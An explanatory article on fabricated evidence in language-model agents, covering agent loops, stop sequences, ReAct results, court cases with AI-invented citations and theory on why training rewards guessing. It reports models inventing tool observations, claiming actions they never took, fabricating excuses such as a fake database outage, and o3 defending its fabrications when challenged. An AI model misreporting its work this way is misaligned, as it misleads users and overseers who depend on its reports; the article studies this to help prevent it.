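# Fabricated evidence in language-model reasoning, and systems that accept evidence only from tools

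## How language-model agents gather and record evidence

A language-model agent is a program built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model by itself only produces text. An agent adds software that lets the model search the web, query a database or run a program, gives it the results, and repeats the cycle until the model produces an answer. Companies use agents to write code, review financial accounts and survey scientific literature, and in most of this work an answer is of little use without evidence to support it.

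Language-model agents sometimes invent evidence. They cite articles that don't exist or report results from database queries that never ran. In response, some engineers have designed systems that accept only the recorded output of a tool as evidence. How much this rule can help depends on how a model produces text and how tool results are mixed into that text.

### Text from a probability distribution

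A language model reads and writes text as tokens. A token may be a whole word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and a page of English contains about 500 to 700 of them, as the software engineer Osmani explains in *Lesson 2* of a course on agents. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). The surrounding software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this step several thousand times to produce a ten-page answer.

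The probabilities come from training, which begins by adjusting the model to give high probability to the tokens that came next in a very large body of text. Predicting a token does not itself involve looking anything up. After the words "revenue in the third quarter was", the likely continuation is a number, and the model can produce one even if the correct figure appears nowhere in the preceding text.

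A model's context is the text it conditions on. In an agent, this includes the developer's instructions, descriptions of the tools, the user's question, what the model has written so far and what the tools have returned. InfoQ (2026) reported that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, appends the model's reasoning and tool calls to the prompt, then passes the whole prompt back to the model for another round. The context window limits the length of the context, to about a million tokens in several models of 2026. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* notes that input and output both count towards this limit, and that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

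The model's own words and a tool's output end up in one sequence. Labels may mark which is which, but the next token depends on the whole sequence, so a figure the model made up at step two is available at step five in the same way as a figure from a database. In their survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) say a main difference between agents and plain chatbots is that an agent's errors can enter while it is planning or reading a result, long before the final answer, and build up over the steps that follow.

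### One question, two runs

Take an invented example. An agent has a single tool, which looks up one figure at a time in a company's revenue table. The table holds 200 for the second quarter (Q2) and 224 for the third (Q3). A user asks how much revenue grew from Q2 to Q3. An honest run goes like this:

1. The harness, meaning the software around the model, sends the model the question and a description of the table tool.
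2. The model generates a line of reasoning, usually called a thought: growth requires both figures, so start with Q2. It then generates a tool call, a request that names the tool and the figure it should fetch. Generation stops there.
3. The harness reads the request, runs the lookup and gets 200.
4. The harness places 200 in the context as an observation and starts the model again.
5. The model requests the Q3 figure, and the harness runs that lookup too and adds a second observation, 224.
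6. The model writes out the division, (224 − 200) / 200 = 0.12, and answers that revenue grew 12%.

The model has no part in step 3. Anthropic writes in its developer guide *How tool use works* that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model outputs a request, and other software carries it out and returns the result. For tools that run on the developer's side, Anthropic describes this process as a loop that continues as long as the model's output ends in a request for a tool.

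The 12% figure appears in neither observation. The table tool returned 200 and 224, and the model calculated the percentage. This matters little here because anyone can redo the calculation from the log, but even a well-behaved agent mixes tool output with the model's own inferences.

In a second run, with the same question and tool, the model generates "According to the revenue table, revenue grew 9% from Q2 to Q3" and stops without requesting a lookup. Because the output contains no tool call, the harness treats it as a finished answer and delivers it to the user, who can't distinguish it from the first run's answer by reading it. The difference shows only in the harness's log, which records two lookups for the first run and none for the second. In *VeriGraph*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) discuss a nearly identical claim, that third-quarter revenue grew 12.3% in a year. They argue that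 readers can trust it only if the agent computed the number from the underlying tables and made the computation available for checking.

### Stop sequences

In a third kind of run, the model generates a valid tool call and then writes the tool's reply itself.

Hugging Face's *Dummy Agent Library*, a lesson from the company's course on agents, demonstrates this with Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta. The prompt describes a weather tool, requires an observation after each action, and calls the observation "the source of truth". When asked about the weather in London, the model wrote a correct request for the tool, then made up an observation (partly cloudy, 12°C) and repeated it in its final answer. The weather function did not exist at that point in the lesson. The prompt had set up a pattern in which the most likely text after an action is an observation.

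The standard remedy is a stop sequence, a string of characters that makes the software halt generation when it appears in the output. Hugging Face set it to "Observation:" and ran the model again, and this time the output ended right after the request. The lesson's code then ran a real function, appended its result (sunny, with low temperatures) to the model's text in the same message, and resumed generation. The final answer now gave the weather the function had returned.

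Developers have used stop sequences this way for years. LangChain's *create_react_agent*, a ready-made agent in a popular programming library, adds the same "Observation:" stop by default, expressly to avoid hallucination. LangChain now marks the function as older and poorly suited to production. Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* describes an earlier format in which the model wrote its tool calls between tags in ordinary text. It tells developers to pass the closing tag as a stop sequence so that the model stops and they can insert the real result.

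The harness provides all of this protection, and if a developer leaves it out, the agent still appears to work. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) studied a harness that had no stop sequence and whose parser gave priority to any line marked as a final answer. When a model wrote an action and a final answer together, the episode ended before the action could run, and the answer reported the result the model had predicted. Stopping at "Observation:" also wouldn't help in the second revenue run above, because the model never wrote an action.

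### Native function calling

In the older style, the harness has to extract the tool call from free text. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) notes that early agents wrote action names and arguments as plain text because native function calling was not yet common. With native function calling, the provider trains the model to produce calls in a fixed format, and the provider's interface returns each call to the developer as a separate object with a function name and arguments.

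OpenAI's *Function calling* guide has the developer describe each tool with a schema, a formal statement of the arguments the tool takes and their types. A strict setting makes every call conform to the schema. Each call also carries an identifier, and the harness returns the result under the same identifier. A log of the run is therefore a simple record of provenance, since it links each observation to the tool and inputs that produced it. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* also treats the point after a call is written and before it runs as the natural time for a safety check.

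The interface can substantially change how often a model calls tools. The open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B issued tool calls in 61% of runs in Gurram's plain-text harness and in 93.5% under native function calling. This is only one model, but the result suggests that a tendency to skip tools may not be a fixed property of the model alone.

When a model calls a tool, it is still generating tokens. OpenAI notes that its system inserts the tool descriptions into the model's instructions, in a syntax the model learned in training. *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a user's post about OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, reproduces part of the raw format, a single stream in which special markers separate the model's reasoning from its messages to the user. By default, the model may call several tools, one, or none. A developer can require at least one call, but in the revenue example the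 model could then look up Q2 and still make up Q3. The strict setting would not help either, because a request for the wrong quarter fits the schema as well as a request for the right one.

### ReAct and the case for tools

The loop of thought, action and observation goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), work from Princeton and Google that interleaved written reasoning with actions. The name joins "reasoning" and "acting". Researchers already knew that models did better on some problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting, but those steps drew only on what the model had learned in training. Other earlier work had models choose actions in an outside environment with little or no written reasoning.

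At step t, the agent has a context cₜ containing all its observations and actions so far, and it chooses its next action according to a policy π(aₜ | cₜ). Yao and colleagues expanded the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all pieces of language. An action from L, called a thought, only lengthens the context, without changing the outside world or returning an observation. The method works because thoughts and observations are stored in the same context, but this also allows an invented observation to be mistaken for a real one.

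The main tests used PaLM-540B, a Google model, with no further training. The prompt contained a few handwritten worked examples, six for HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require at least two Wikipedia passages. The agent could search for a Wikipedia page and get its first five sentences, look for a string within the page, or finish with an answer. The researchers then drew 50 correct and 50 incorrect runs each from ReAct and chain-of-thought prompting, and labelled all 200 by hand.

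| HotpotQA runs, labelled by hand | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that rested on hallucinated reasoning or facts | 6% | 14% |
| Failures from hallucinated reasoning or facts | 0% | 56% |
| Failures from faulty reasoning | 47% | 16% |
| Failures because the search found nothing useful | 23% | – |
| Failures only because the wording differed from the reference answer | 29% | 28% |

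The drop from 56% to 0% is large even for samples of 50, at 28 runs against none. The difference among correct answers is only seven runs against three. These percentages are shares of each method's successes or failures, so they don't measure how often each method was right. ReAct was right slightly less often on HotpotQA (27.4% against 29.4%) but more often on FEVER, a test of checking factual claims against Wikipedia (60.9% against 56.3%). The failure shares also add up to about 100% for each method, so each failed run apparently got only one label, and an invented fact in a run labeled as faulty reasoning would not be counted.

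The best HotpotQA score, 35.1%, came from a hybrid that ran ReAct first and, if it produced no answer within seven steps, switched to a majority vote among 21 chain-of-thought answers. This fallback raised the score by drawing on the model's memory instead of tool results. A system that accepts evidence only from tools cannot use the fallback, so it loses that gain.

Giving an agent a tool makes honest evidence possible, but does not ensure that the agent uses the tool or reports its results faithfully. Gurram found agents reporting tool results when no tool had run, at rates that varied widely between models. Jin and colleagues gave ReAct-style agents a tool for running code, and for four leading proprietary models, roughly a quarter of the claims in the answers could not be recovered from the record of the run. Their remedy is an evidence graph, a network that links each claim to the data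 behind it. These findings give reason to doubt Yao and colleagues' view that people could readily tell, in a ReAct run, what came from the model's internal knowledge and what came from outside.

### Provenance, support and truth

Three questions apply to any evidence an agent offers: whether it came from where the agent says it did (provenance), whether it gives good reason to believe the particular claim (support), and whether what it states is true (truth).

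The answers to these questions can differ. The run that claimed 9% growth fails on provenance because the figure did not come from a lookup, and it would still fail if the model had happened to write 12%. If the agent instead fetches 200 and 224 and then reports that profit grew 12%, the figures are authentic, but they are revenue figures and do not support a claim about profit. If a clerk typed 224 into the table when the real figure was 242, the agent's two lookups are genuine and its arithmetic is sound, but the answer is still wrong because revenue grew 21%.

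Designers of tool-based systems know about these gaps. Jin and colleagues write that one check in their system "enforces provenance, not semantic truth". The check confirms that a claim is based on a value the program computed, but an agent can still describe that value misleadingly. The Hugging Face lesson contains an accidental example of the last gap. The function that replaced the model's invented weather was a stand-in that returned the same sunny, cold forecast for every city.

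## What counts as fabricated evidence

Evidence is fabricated when an agent or a person supports a claim with a source, quotation, value, action or result that does not exist or that they never obtained. If an answer presents evidence as coming from a particular origin, such as a court judgment, a database or a program run, the evidence is fabricated if that origin does not exist or if the evidence did not come from it in the way the answer describes. This test does not depend on whether the claim is true or on what anyone intended.

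False claims, misreadings, honest inferences and lies can resemble fabricated evidence but are distinct from it. A false claim can rest on real evidence, as with the clerk's mistyped revenue figure. Someone who misreads a source, for instance by taking revenue for profit, also starts from real evidence. An honest inference, such as the 12% growth rate, goes beyond what the tools returned, but the agent correctly presents it as a calculation. A lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive. People can lie with genuine evidence by leaving out the inconvenient parts, and they can pass on fabricated evidence in good faith.

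According to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Prosecutor Used Fabricated Quotes in Court Filing* (2026), a magistrate judge wrote that a government lawyer had filed a response with "fabricated quotations and misstatements of case holdings" in a veteran's lawsuit against the US Department of Defense over health benefits, and had then made "false or misleading statements" about how they got there. The lawyer had first said that he filed an unfinished draft by mistake, as Law360's *Judge Publicly Scolds 'Disgraced' Ex-Prosecutor For AI Errors* recounts. He later reportedly admitted using AI to help write the response, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1434*. The quotations were fabricated whether or not he knew it when he filed them, and the deception was in what he told the court afterwards.

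### True claims with invented support

In October 2026 the High Court in London ruled on a challenge to the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the main public prosecutor in England and Wales. A senior prosecutor had decided in April to continue prosecuting a child, and her written record relied in three places on *R v J*, supposedly a judgment from 2024. Both sides accepted in court that no such judgment exists (Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*).

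The prosecutor said she had meant *R v JTB*, a House of Lords decision from 2009. The child's lawyers replied that her legal propositions weren't in that case either. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error made no difference to the outcome. They focused on whether any principle she attributed to *R v J* was wrong in law or contrary to CPS guidance. The child's barrister accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected her criticisms of the others.

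The court therefore found nothing wrong with the principles, although the case cited for them did not exist. A test that scores only final answers would mark the prosecutor's record as correct. But the citation gave readers no reason to believe the principles, and the lawyers and judges had to check each one against other sources.

The judges did not say where *R v J* came from. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026), the Guardian understands that it came from an AI response during an internet search. The CPS mentioned only legal research on the internet. If the Guardian is right, the prosecutor found the citation through a real search, but the evidence was still fabricated because no court ever gave that judgment. An agent with a search tool could pick up a false citation in the same way.

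Such uncertainty also affects the statistics. The barrister Matthew Lee's list of British cases reached 100 entries that month, but *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counts suspected cases as well as confirmed ones, so the total can't measure how often AI invents a citation.

### Invented sources and invented words

In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court held a defence lawyer in contempt and fined him $5,000 over his brief in a murder appeal. He had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. The brief he filed contained made-up police testimony and, apparently, invented statements that the gunman wore dark pants and a white shirt.

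Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) reports that the court distinguished between two groups of witnesses in the brief. Four witnesses, including two police officers, did not exist. Three others were real people to whom the brief attributed false testimony, including a man who supposedly said that the defendant had threatened him. False testimony is harder to catch when the witness is real, because checking a witness list isn't enough and someone has to read what the witness actually said. The lawyer had supplied at least part of the trial record, so a simple lack of material doesn't explain the inventions.

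A similar problem arose in a Delaware dispute over legal fees, where the plaintiffs' lawyers filed a brief in January 2026 that they had revised with a generative AI tool. Their opponents pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions, and the plaintiffs' side filed a corrected version the next day. The judge in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026) found that counsel had "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis".

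The corrected brief still cited one case, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for the principle that fiduciaries (people who manage something on behalf of others) almost always have a personal financial stake aligned with the entities they serve. The lawyers had insisted that their authorities were real and supported their arguments. *Perconti* is real, but it concerns the use of corporate money for personal benefit and does not state that principle. Deleting the quotation marks withdrew the original brief's claim about the wording of its cases but left its claim about their content in place.

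A lawyer who had read *Perconti* and badly misunderstood it could have written the same sentence, and it would then be a misreading, not a fabrication. Telling the two apart requires knowing how the sentence was produced, and in this case counsel admitted filing AI output without verifying it. The output came from an AI search product. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in November Will ordered the lawyer who signed the brief, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500. The plaintiffs had won the fee dispute anyway.

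### Invented actions, results and excuses

Chatbots also claim to have done things that they have no means of doing. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, looked for such exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that people had with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. The service used to collect them gave the models no web access, no file uploads and no way to run code. Its configuration is public, so if the assistant described a page it claimed to have opened, readers can be sure that it made up the contents, which is rarely possible with chat logs.

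O'Brien and colleagues took 11,429 conversations about the programming language Python and had a language model flag those in which the user seemed to expect a capability the assistant lacked. They then checked all 754 flagged conversations by hand and kept 450. In a typical case, the user pasted a web address and told the assistant to fetch data from it. The assistant sometimes refused explicitly, sometimes answered with qualifications, and sometimes went along with the request as though it had the capability, which O'Brien and colleagues call fabricated compliance. Explicit refusals were a minority, and among the most frequent misconceptions, they were rarest where compliance was easiest to fake.

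That last finding is worrying because the easiest fakes are presumably also the hardest for users to spot. The figure of 450 conversations, about 4% of the sample, counts mistaken expectations rather than fabrications, and some users may just have been testing the assistant. The models are also old, and an agent with a working browser has fewer occasions to pretend to have one.

An agent that has tools can still invent their output, as Llama 4 Scout did with the London weather in Hugging Face's lesson.

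An agent can also invent a reason for not answering. Suppose the revenue lookup returns 224, but the agent tells the user that the database is offline. The agent is claiming that no answer is available, and the outage is fabricated evidence for that claim. Users may well accept this excuse more readily than a made-up figure, because an agent that declines to answer looks careful.

### Fabrication among agent hallucinations

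Researchers usually discuss these failures as hallucination, a much wider term. Lin and colleagues define agent hallucinations as "fictitious or erroneous operations" that arise from overconfident behaviour, and sort them into five types by where they occur in the agent's work: reasoning, execution, perception, memorization and communication. The reasoning type includes misunderstanding the user's goal, breaking it into the wrong steps and planning a step badly, all of which an agent can do without offering any evidence.

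The five types follow from a formal model of the agent's loop. At step t the agent has a goal g and a belief state bₜ, its internal picture of the situation. It forms a plan pₜ = Φ(bₜ, g) and turns the plan into an action aₜ = E(bₜ, pₜ), which may be a tool call or just generated text. The environment moves to a new state sₜ₊₁, and the agent receives an observation oₜ₊₁ = Z(sₜ₊₁, bₜ, aₜ). It then stores the action and observation in memory and updates its beliefs. Agents in a team also send messages to each other. The types of fabrication map onto this loop roughly as follows.

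| Kind of fabrication | Example | Closest type in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| A source that does not exist | *R v J* | Execution (generating text) |
| A real source with invented words | False testimony from real New Mexico witnesses | Execution (generating text) |
| An action never taken | Answering as though a link had been opened | Execution (using a tool) |
| A result never returned | The made-up London weather | Perception |
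| An invented reason for not answering | An outage that did not happen | Perception |

The last two rows fit poorly because, in the formula for observations, a real observation depends on sₜ₊₁, the actual state of the world. When a model writes the observation itself, sₜ₊₁ drops out and only the earlier text determines the result. Llama 4 Scout's forecast would have been much the same if London had been in a heatwave. Sorting errors by stage helps a developer find which component to repair. It is less useful for judging evidence, because a fabrication arises in one stage but looks like the output of another, in this case perception. The survey's memory and communication stages matter mostly afterwards, when the agent saves an invented result or passes it to another agent as a finding.

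Lin and colleagues also describe an older distinction, from work on plain language models, between factuality hallucinations, which conflict with verifiable facts, and faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's input. A true statement with an invented source can fit neither category. For example, suppose an agent answers "12%, according to the revenue table" without having opened the table, and 12% happens to be correct. The answer then matches the facts and addresses the user's question.

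### Hard cases

Suppose a model learned during training that the company's third-quarter revenue was 224, and it writes "the table shows 224" without a lookup. The evidence is fabricated even though the number is correct and appears in the table, because the model describes a lookup that never took place. Writing "224, from memory" would have been fine. If the company has since revised the figure to 230, a lookup would return 230, but the model would still write 224. O'Brien and colleagues point out that programmers may trust an answer about a software library more if they think the assistant has searched the official documentation. A false report of a lookup gets that extra trust without the checking that would justify it.

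A correct citation from memory counts as fabricated evidence only if the model says or implies that it has just consulted the source. For example, a model might recall that the judge in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, held that a fake opinion is not "existing law". A reader can look up the case and confirm the holding. A system that accepts only tool outputs would reject this citation even if the model never implied that it had just read the judgment, so the system's rule is stricter than the definition.

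An average that an agent reports often appears in no tool output, but that alone doesn't make it fabricated. If an agent looks up 200 and 224 and reports a mean of 212, it has made an honest inference, and if it reports 215, it has made an arithmetic mistake. The same 212 is fabricated if the agent looked up only the first figure and supplied the second itself, or if it says the table lists an average when the table has no such row. Saying "I ran a script to compute the mean" when no script ran is also fabricated evidence, even if the mean is correct, because the agent invented the action that supposedly checked it.

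Readers expect the exact words inside quotation marks, so a paraphrase placed there contains invented wording even if it is fair to the source. Removing the marks fully repairs a fair paraphrase, but it would not have repaired a motion in another Delaware case, *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock*. The motion attributed the sentence "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery" to an earlier decision, which was about a request for an arrest warrant. The judge could not find the sentence in any case, in Delaware or elsewhere. The definition covers both kinds of error, which may seem harsh for a slightly misremembered quotation, but misleading a reader about a few words does far less harm than misleading them about the law.

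A guess that the agent labels as a guess isn't fabricated evidence, because the agent offers no support for it. It becomes fabricated evidence if the agent later drops the label and treats the guess as data. For example, an agent may write "Q3 was probably around 220" at step two of its reasoning, use 220 in a calculation at step five, and give the user the result as if every input had come from the table. This can happen without an obvious invention at any single step.

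### Lying or confabulation

People who describe these failures as lying can point out that the agent had the information it needed to tell the truth. Its context records the run, so if no lookup appears there, the agent can hardly claim ignorance when it reports one. The false report also makes unfinished work look finished. And models sometimes defend their fabrications. O'Brien and colleagues quote a technical report which found that OpenAI's o3 often made up actions and "elaborately justifies the fabrications when confronted by the user".

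Others prefer the word confabulation, a term from neurology. Some patients with damaged memory fill the gaps with events that never happened, and they believe what they are saying. On this view, a model that invents an observation is continuing a text in the likeliest way, with no plan to mislead anyone. The weather example is good evidence for this view. After the developers added one stop string, the same model was given the real result and reported it accurately. A model that was lying to gain something would not have stopped because of a change in text processing. Confabulation can also explain o3's excuses, because people in ordinary writing often defend a claim when someone doubts it, and a model trained on such writing may do the same.

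Neither "lying" nor "confabulation" describes fabricated evidence well. Lying requires believing that a statement is false and confabulation requires believing that it is true, but it is unclear whether a model has either belief about its own past actions. An experiment could partly test this by varying the chance of detection while keeping the task the same. If a model fabricates less when told that someone will read the log, that would suggest it is responding to the risk of exposure, although the warning might also just prompt it to take more care.

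Courts have mostly not had to decide whether fabrication requires intent, at least for the humans involved. The New Mexico lawyer called his brief "an honest mistake", and the justices held him in contempt for failing to verify it. The Delaware rule requires "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so carelessness is enough to break it. A New York bill from November 2026, which Brinsa describes, would make it misconduct for a judge to use fabricated legal authority knowingly or recklessly. It covers materially false descriptions of real decisions as well as decisions that don't exist, and it exempts good-faith interpretation of unsettled law. Under the bill, whether an authority is fabricated doesn't depend on the judge's state of mind, which is a separate condition for misconduct.

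The same separation works for agents, but the choice of remedy still depends on intent. If a model is only filling gaps, it may be enough to stop generation at the right point and to make "not found" an acceptable answer. A model that fabricates strategically could still make its claims look well supported despite those measures, for example by citing real documents that have little to do with them. Guarding against such a model requires a record of what the tools returned that the model cannot write to.

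## Why training rewards plausible guesses

A model that fills gaps with invented details may be doing what its training rewarded. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, leads to some false statements even if every sentence in that text is true. They argue that post-training, the later stage in which developers turn the model into a useful assistant, could remove these errors. But most of the tests developers use to compare models give "I don't know" the same mark as a wrong answer, so a model scores higher by guessing.

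The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

### Sorting text and generating it

The first half of the argument is a theorem. Kalai and colleagues divide a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E. The training text follows a probability distribution p that gives errors no probability. The trained model has its own distribution, p̂, and its error rate is the total probability it gives to errors, err = p̂(E).

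The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real training text is full of mistakes, and a model that copies them will make more errors than the theorem requires. The theorem covers any method of fitting a probability distribution to text, including methods that don't produce text one token at a time.

The key step compares generating text with a task that looks easier, sorting it. Imagine a quiz in which half the items come from the training distribution, and so are valid, while the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. The player has to say which is which. Kalai and colleagues call this the Is-It-Valid (IIV) problem. A language model can play without extra training because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to label a text x valid if p̂(x) > 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and to label it an error otherwise. The share of quiz items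 this rule gets wrong is err_iiv. The theorem then states:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is tiny when errors far outnumber valid texts. The last term is δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of texts the rule labels valid. It is the difference between the total probability of those texts under the model and under the training distribution.

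The proof covers both ways the rule can fail, by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid text. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, and the model generates each accepted error with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its share of the quiz. If the rejected texts make up a share b of the training distribution, they add b/2 to err_iiv. The model gives the rejected texts a total probability of at least b − δ. The valid ones among them account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, since each has probability 1/|E| or less, and the rest goes to errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

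Suppose 100 households each have a water meter with a three-digit reading, and the only texts are statements such as "household 17's meter reads 482". Of the 100,000 possible statements, 100 are valid and 99,900 are errors. The training distribution gives each correct reading a probability of 0.01, but the model's training sample covers only 80 households. The model gives 0.01 to each of the 80 readings it saw and spreads the remaining 0.20 probability evenly over the 20,000 statements about the other households, or 0.00001 each.

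The threshold, 1/99,900, is just above 0.00001, so the rule accepts the 80 known readings and rejects everything else. It is wrong only about the 20 correct readings that the model never saw. Each makes up 0.005 of the quiz, which gives err_iiv = 0.10. Both distributions give the accepted texts a probability of 0.80, so δ = 0. The bound is 0.20 − 0.001 − 0, or 19.9%. The model's actual error rate is 0.20 × 999/1,000, or 19.98%, so the bound is almost exact.

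### Facts that appear once

In the example, anyone can count the households missing from the sample. For real training text, researchers have to estimate the missing mass, the probability that the next fact drawn from the same source is not in the sample. Alan Turing found a simple way to do this, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the fraction of observations in the sample that occurred only once. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings were of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting is a new species is about 20%.

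Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, connected this estimate to language models. They considered arbitrary facts, which no pattern in the training data can predict, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. For such facts, a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the fraction that appear exactly once in training. The 2025 paper extended the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". With probability of at least 99%,

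err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N. E_c is the set of wrong answers to question c, and the formula uses the size of the smallest such set, which is 364 for birthdays.

If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in training, a base model (one that has only been pretrained) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This approximation requires a large N, the number of training examples. With δ = 0, the formula gives a minimum of 19% for a billion examples, but less than 8% for a million.

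The number of facts seen once in training indicates how many facts the model has never seen. The once-seen facts are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong, since it may have memorised them. In the proof, Kalai and colleagues point out that the answer to an unseen question had no influence on training, so it might as well have been drawn at random afterwards, and no learning method can do better than chance on it.

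### Evidence as a collection of arbitrary facts

The paper's main example is birthdays, and it doesn't apply the theorem to evidence, but many of the details that make evidence checkable fit its description. A court assigns case numbers in order of filing, so the names of the parties don't reveal the number. A sentence's page number depends on the edition's typesetting. A water meter reading depends on how much water a household used. In each case, a model can infer from the surrounding text what kind of answer to give, such as a number with the right number of digits, but not the correct answer.

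Quotations fit this analysis less well because their wording is not random; grammar and subject matter narrow it down. A model can therefore produce a good paraphrase more easily than a correct case number. Quotations do fit in other respects, since a witness's exact words may appear in a single transcript and have so many plausible wrong versions that the term 2/min|E_c| is negligible.

Private records also differ from birthdays in that most companies' meter readings and revenue tables never appear in the training text. The theorem assumes that users' questions come from the same distribution as that text, so the singleton rate can't serve as an estimate for these records. But a model with no other access to them still has no information on which to base an answer.

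The theorem does not explain the best-known kind of fabricated evidence, invented titles of books and articles. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a revised version of the argument published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues expect references to have a low singleton rate. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so a title usually appears on a personal page, in a catalogue and in other people's bibliographies. Well-known judgments presumably have a low singleton rate too.

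For such cases they suggest a different cause, which is that the model is poorly suited to the facts it has to store. Their simplest example is the trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the two before it. It can't use an earlier "she" or "he" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", so it gets at least half of such sentences wrong however much text it is trained on. Modern models don't have this weakness, but a neural network still stores titles less reliably than a database does. Kalai and Vempala concluded that a model can benefit from looking facts up in a database even if the database contains only the model's training data. An invented title and an invented page number in the same footnote may therefore have different causes.

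### Calibration, silence and breadth

The bound is informative only when δ is small. Kalai and colleagues call δ a measure of miscalibration, by analogy with a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain. Calibration in this sense concerns how often the model generates a text, so a badly calibrated model can still report its confidence accurately.

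They also explain why pretraining should keep δ small. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale all probabilities to total 1. At s = 1, the slope of the training loss (the quantity that pretraining minimises) with respect to s has magnitude δ. If δ isn't zero, a small change in s would reduce the loss, so an easy improvement remains. The argument requires a model flexible enough to make that change, which is plausible for large ones. In OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. This is consistent with the argument, although calibration on multiple-choice answers is not quite the quantity in the theorem.

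Two models in the meter example make no errors. One outputs "I don't know" every time. The training distribution contained no such sentence, so δ = 1 and the bound falls below zero. The other repeats the 80 readings it saw, with probability 0.0125 each, and produces no text about the remaining households. It puts all its probability on texts that should have 0.80, so δ = 0.20, which cancels the bound. Neither model contradicts the theorem, because they avoid errors by failing to match the distribution of the text, which is pretraining's task.

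The theorem therefore doesn't show that finished assistants must make things up. The inequality applies to them too, but post-training can make δ so large that the inequality holds even for a model that makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that never hallucinates because it uses only a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, lists the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a common misconception.

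Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, and by Alkis Kalavasis and others, showing that for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or leave out some valid text. The model that covers only 80 households leaves out valid text. This is often a good trade-off for an agent that reports evidence, since a missing page number is easier to repair than a false one. It would be a poor trade-off for a model asked to brainstorm or write fiction.

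### Giving up calibration is not enough

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that training a model to be uncalibrated does not eliminate its errors unless the model also stops saying new things. They say a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. The training data is assumed to be true, so any model that hallucinates also innovates. Their main result is the converse, that a model that innovates also hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/|U|, where K is an upper bound on the number of true statements and U is the set of statements not in the training data. True statements are rare among all plausible ones, so this probability is usually close to 1.

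They also prove a lower bound on the hallucination rate. If a model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, nearly all of it falls on false ones, because true ones are scarce. If it concentrates its probability on a few, those few are almost certainly false, because the model had no basis for choosing them. In either case, with the same probability of at least 1 − K/|U|, the hallucination rate is at least 1/(K + 1) of the innovation rate.

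In the meter example, a model using the second strategy might report the 80 known readings correctly and say "500" for each of the other 20 households, producing each of those 20 answers with probability 0.01. This model is miscalibrated, with δ close to 0.20, so the bound of Kalai and colleagues would allow an error rate of zero, but the model will be wrong almost 20% of the time.

Das and Srivastava's basic result doesn't quite fit this case, because it assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and a second reading for a known household cannot be true. Their relaxed version allows the likelihoods to differ from the average by a fixed factor, which is about five here. It shows that, with a probability of at least 90%, the model's error rate is at least 19%.

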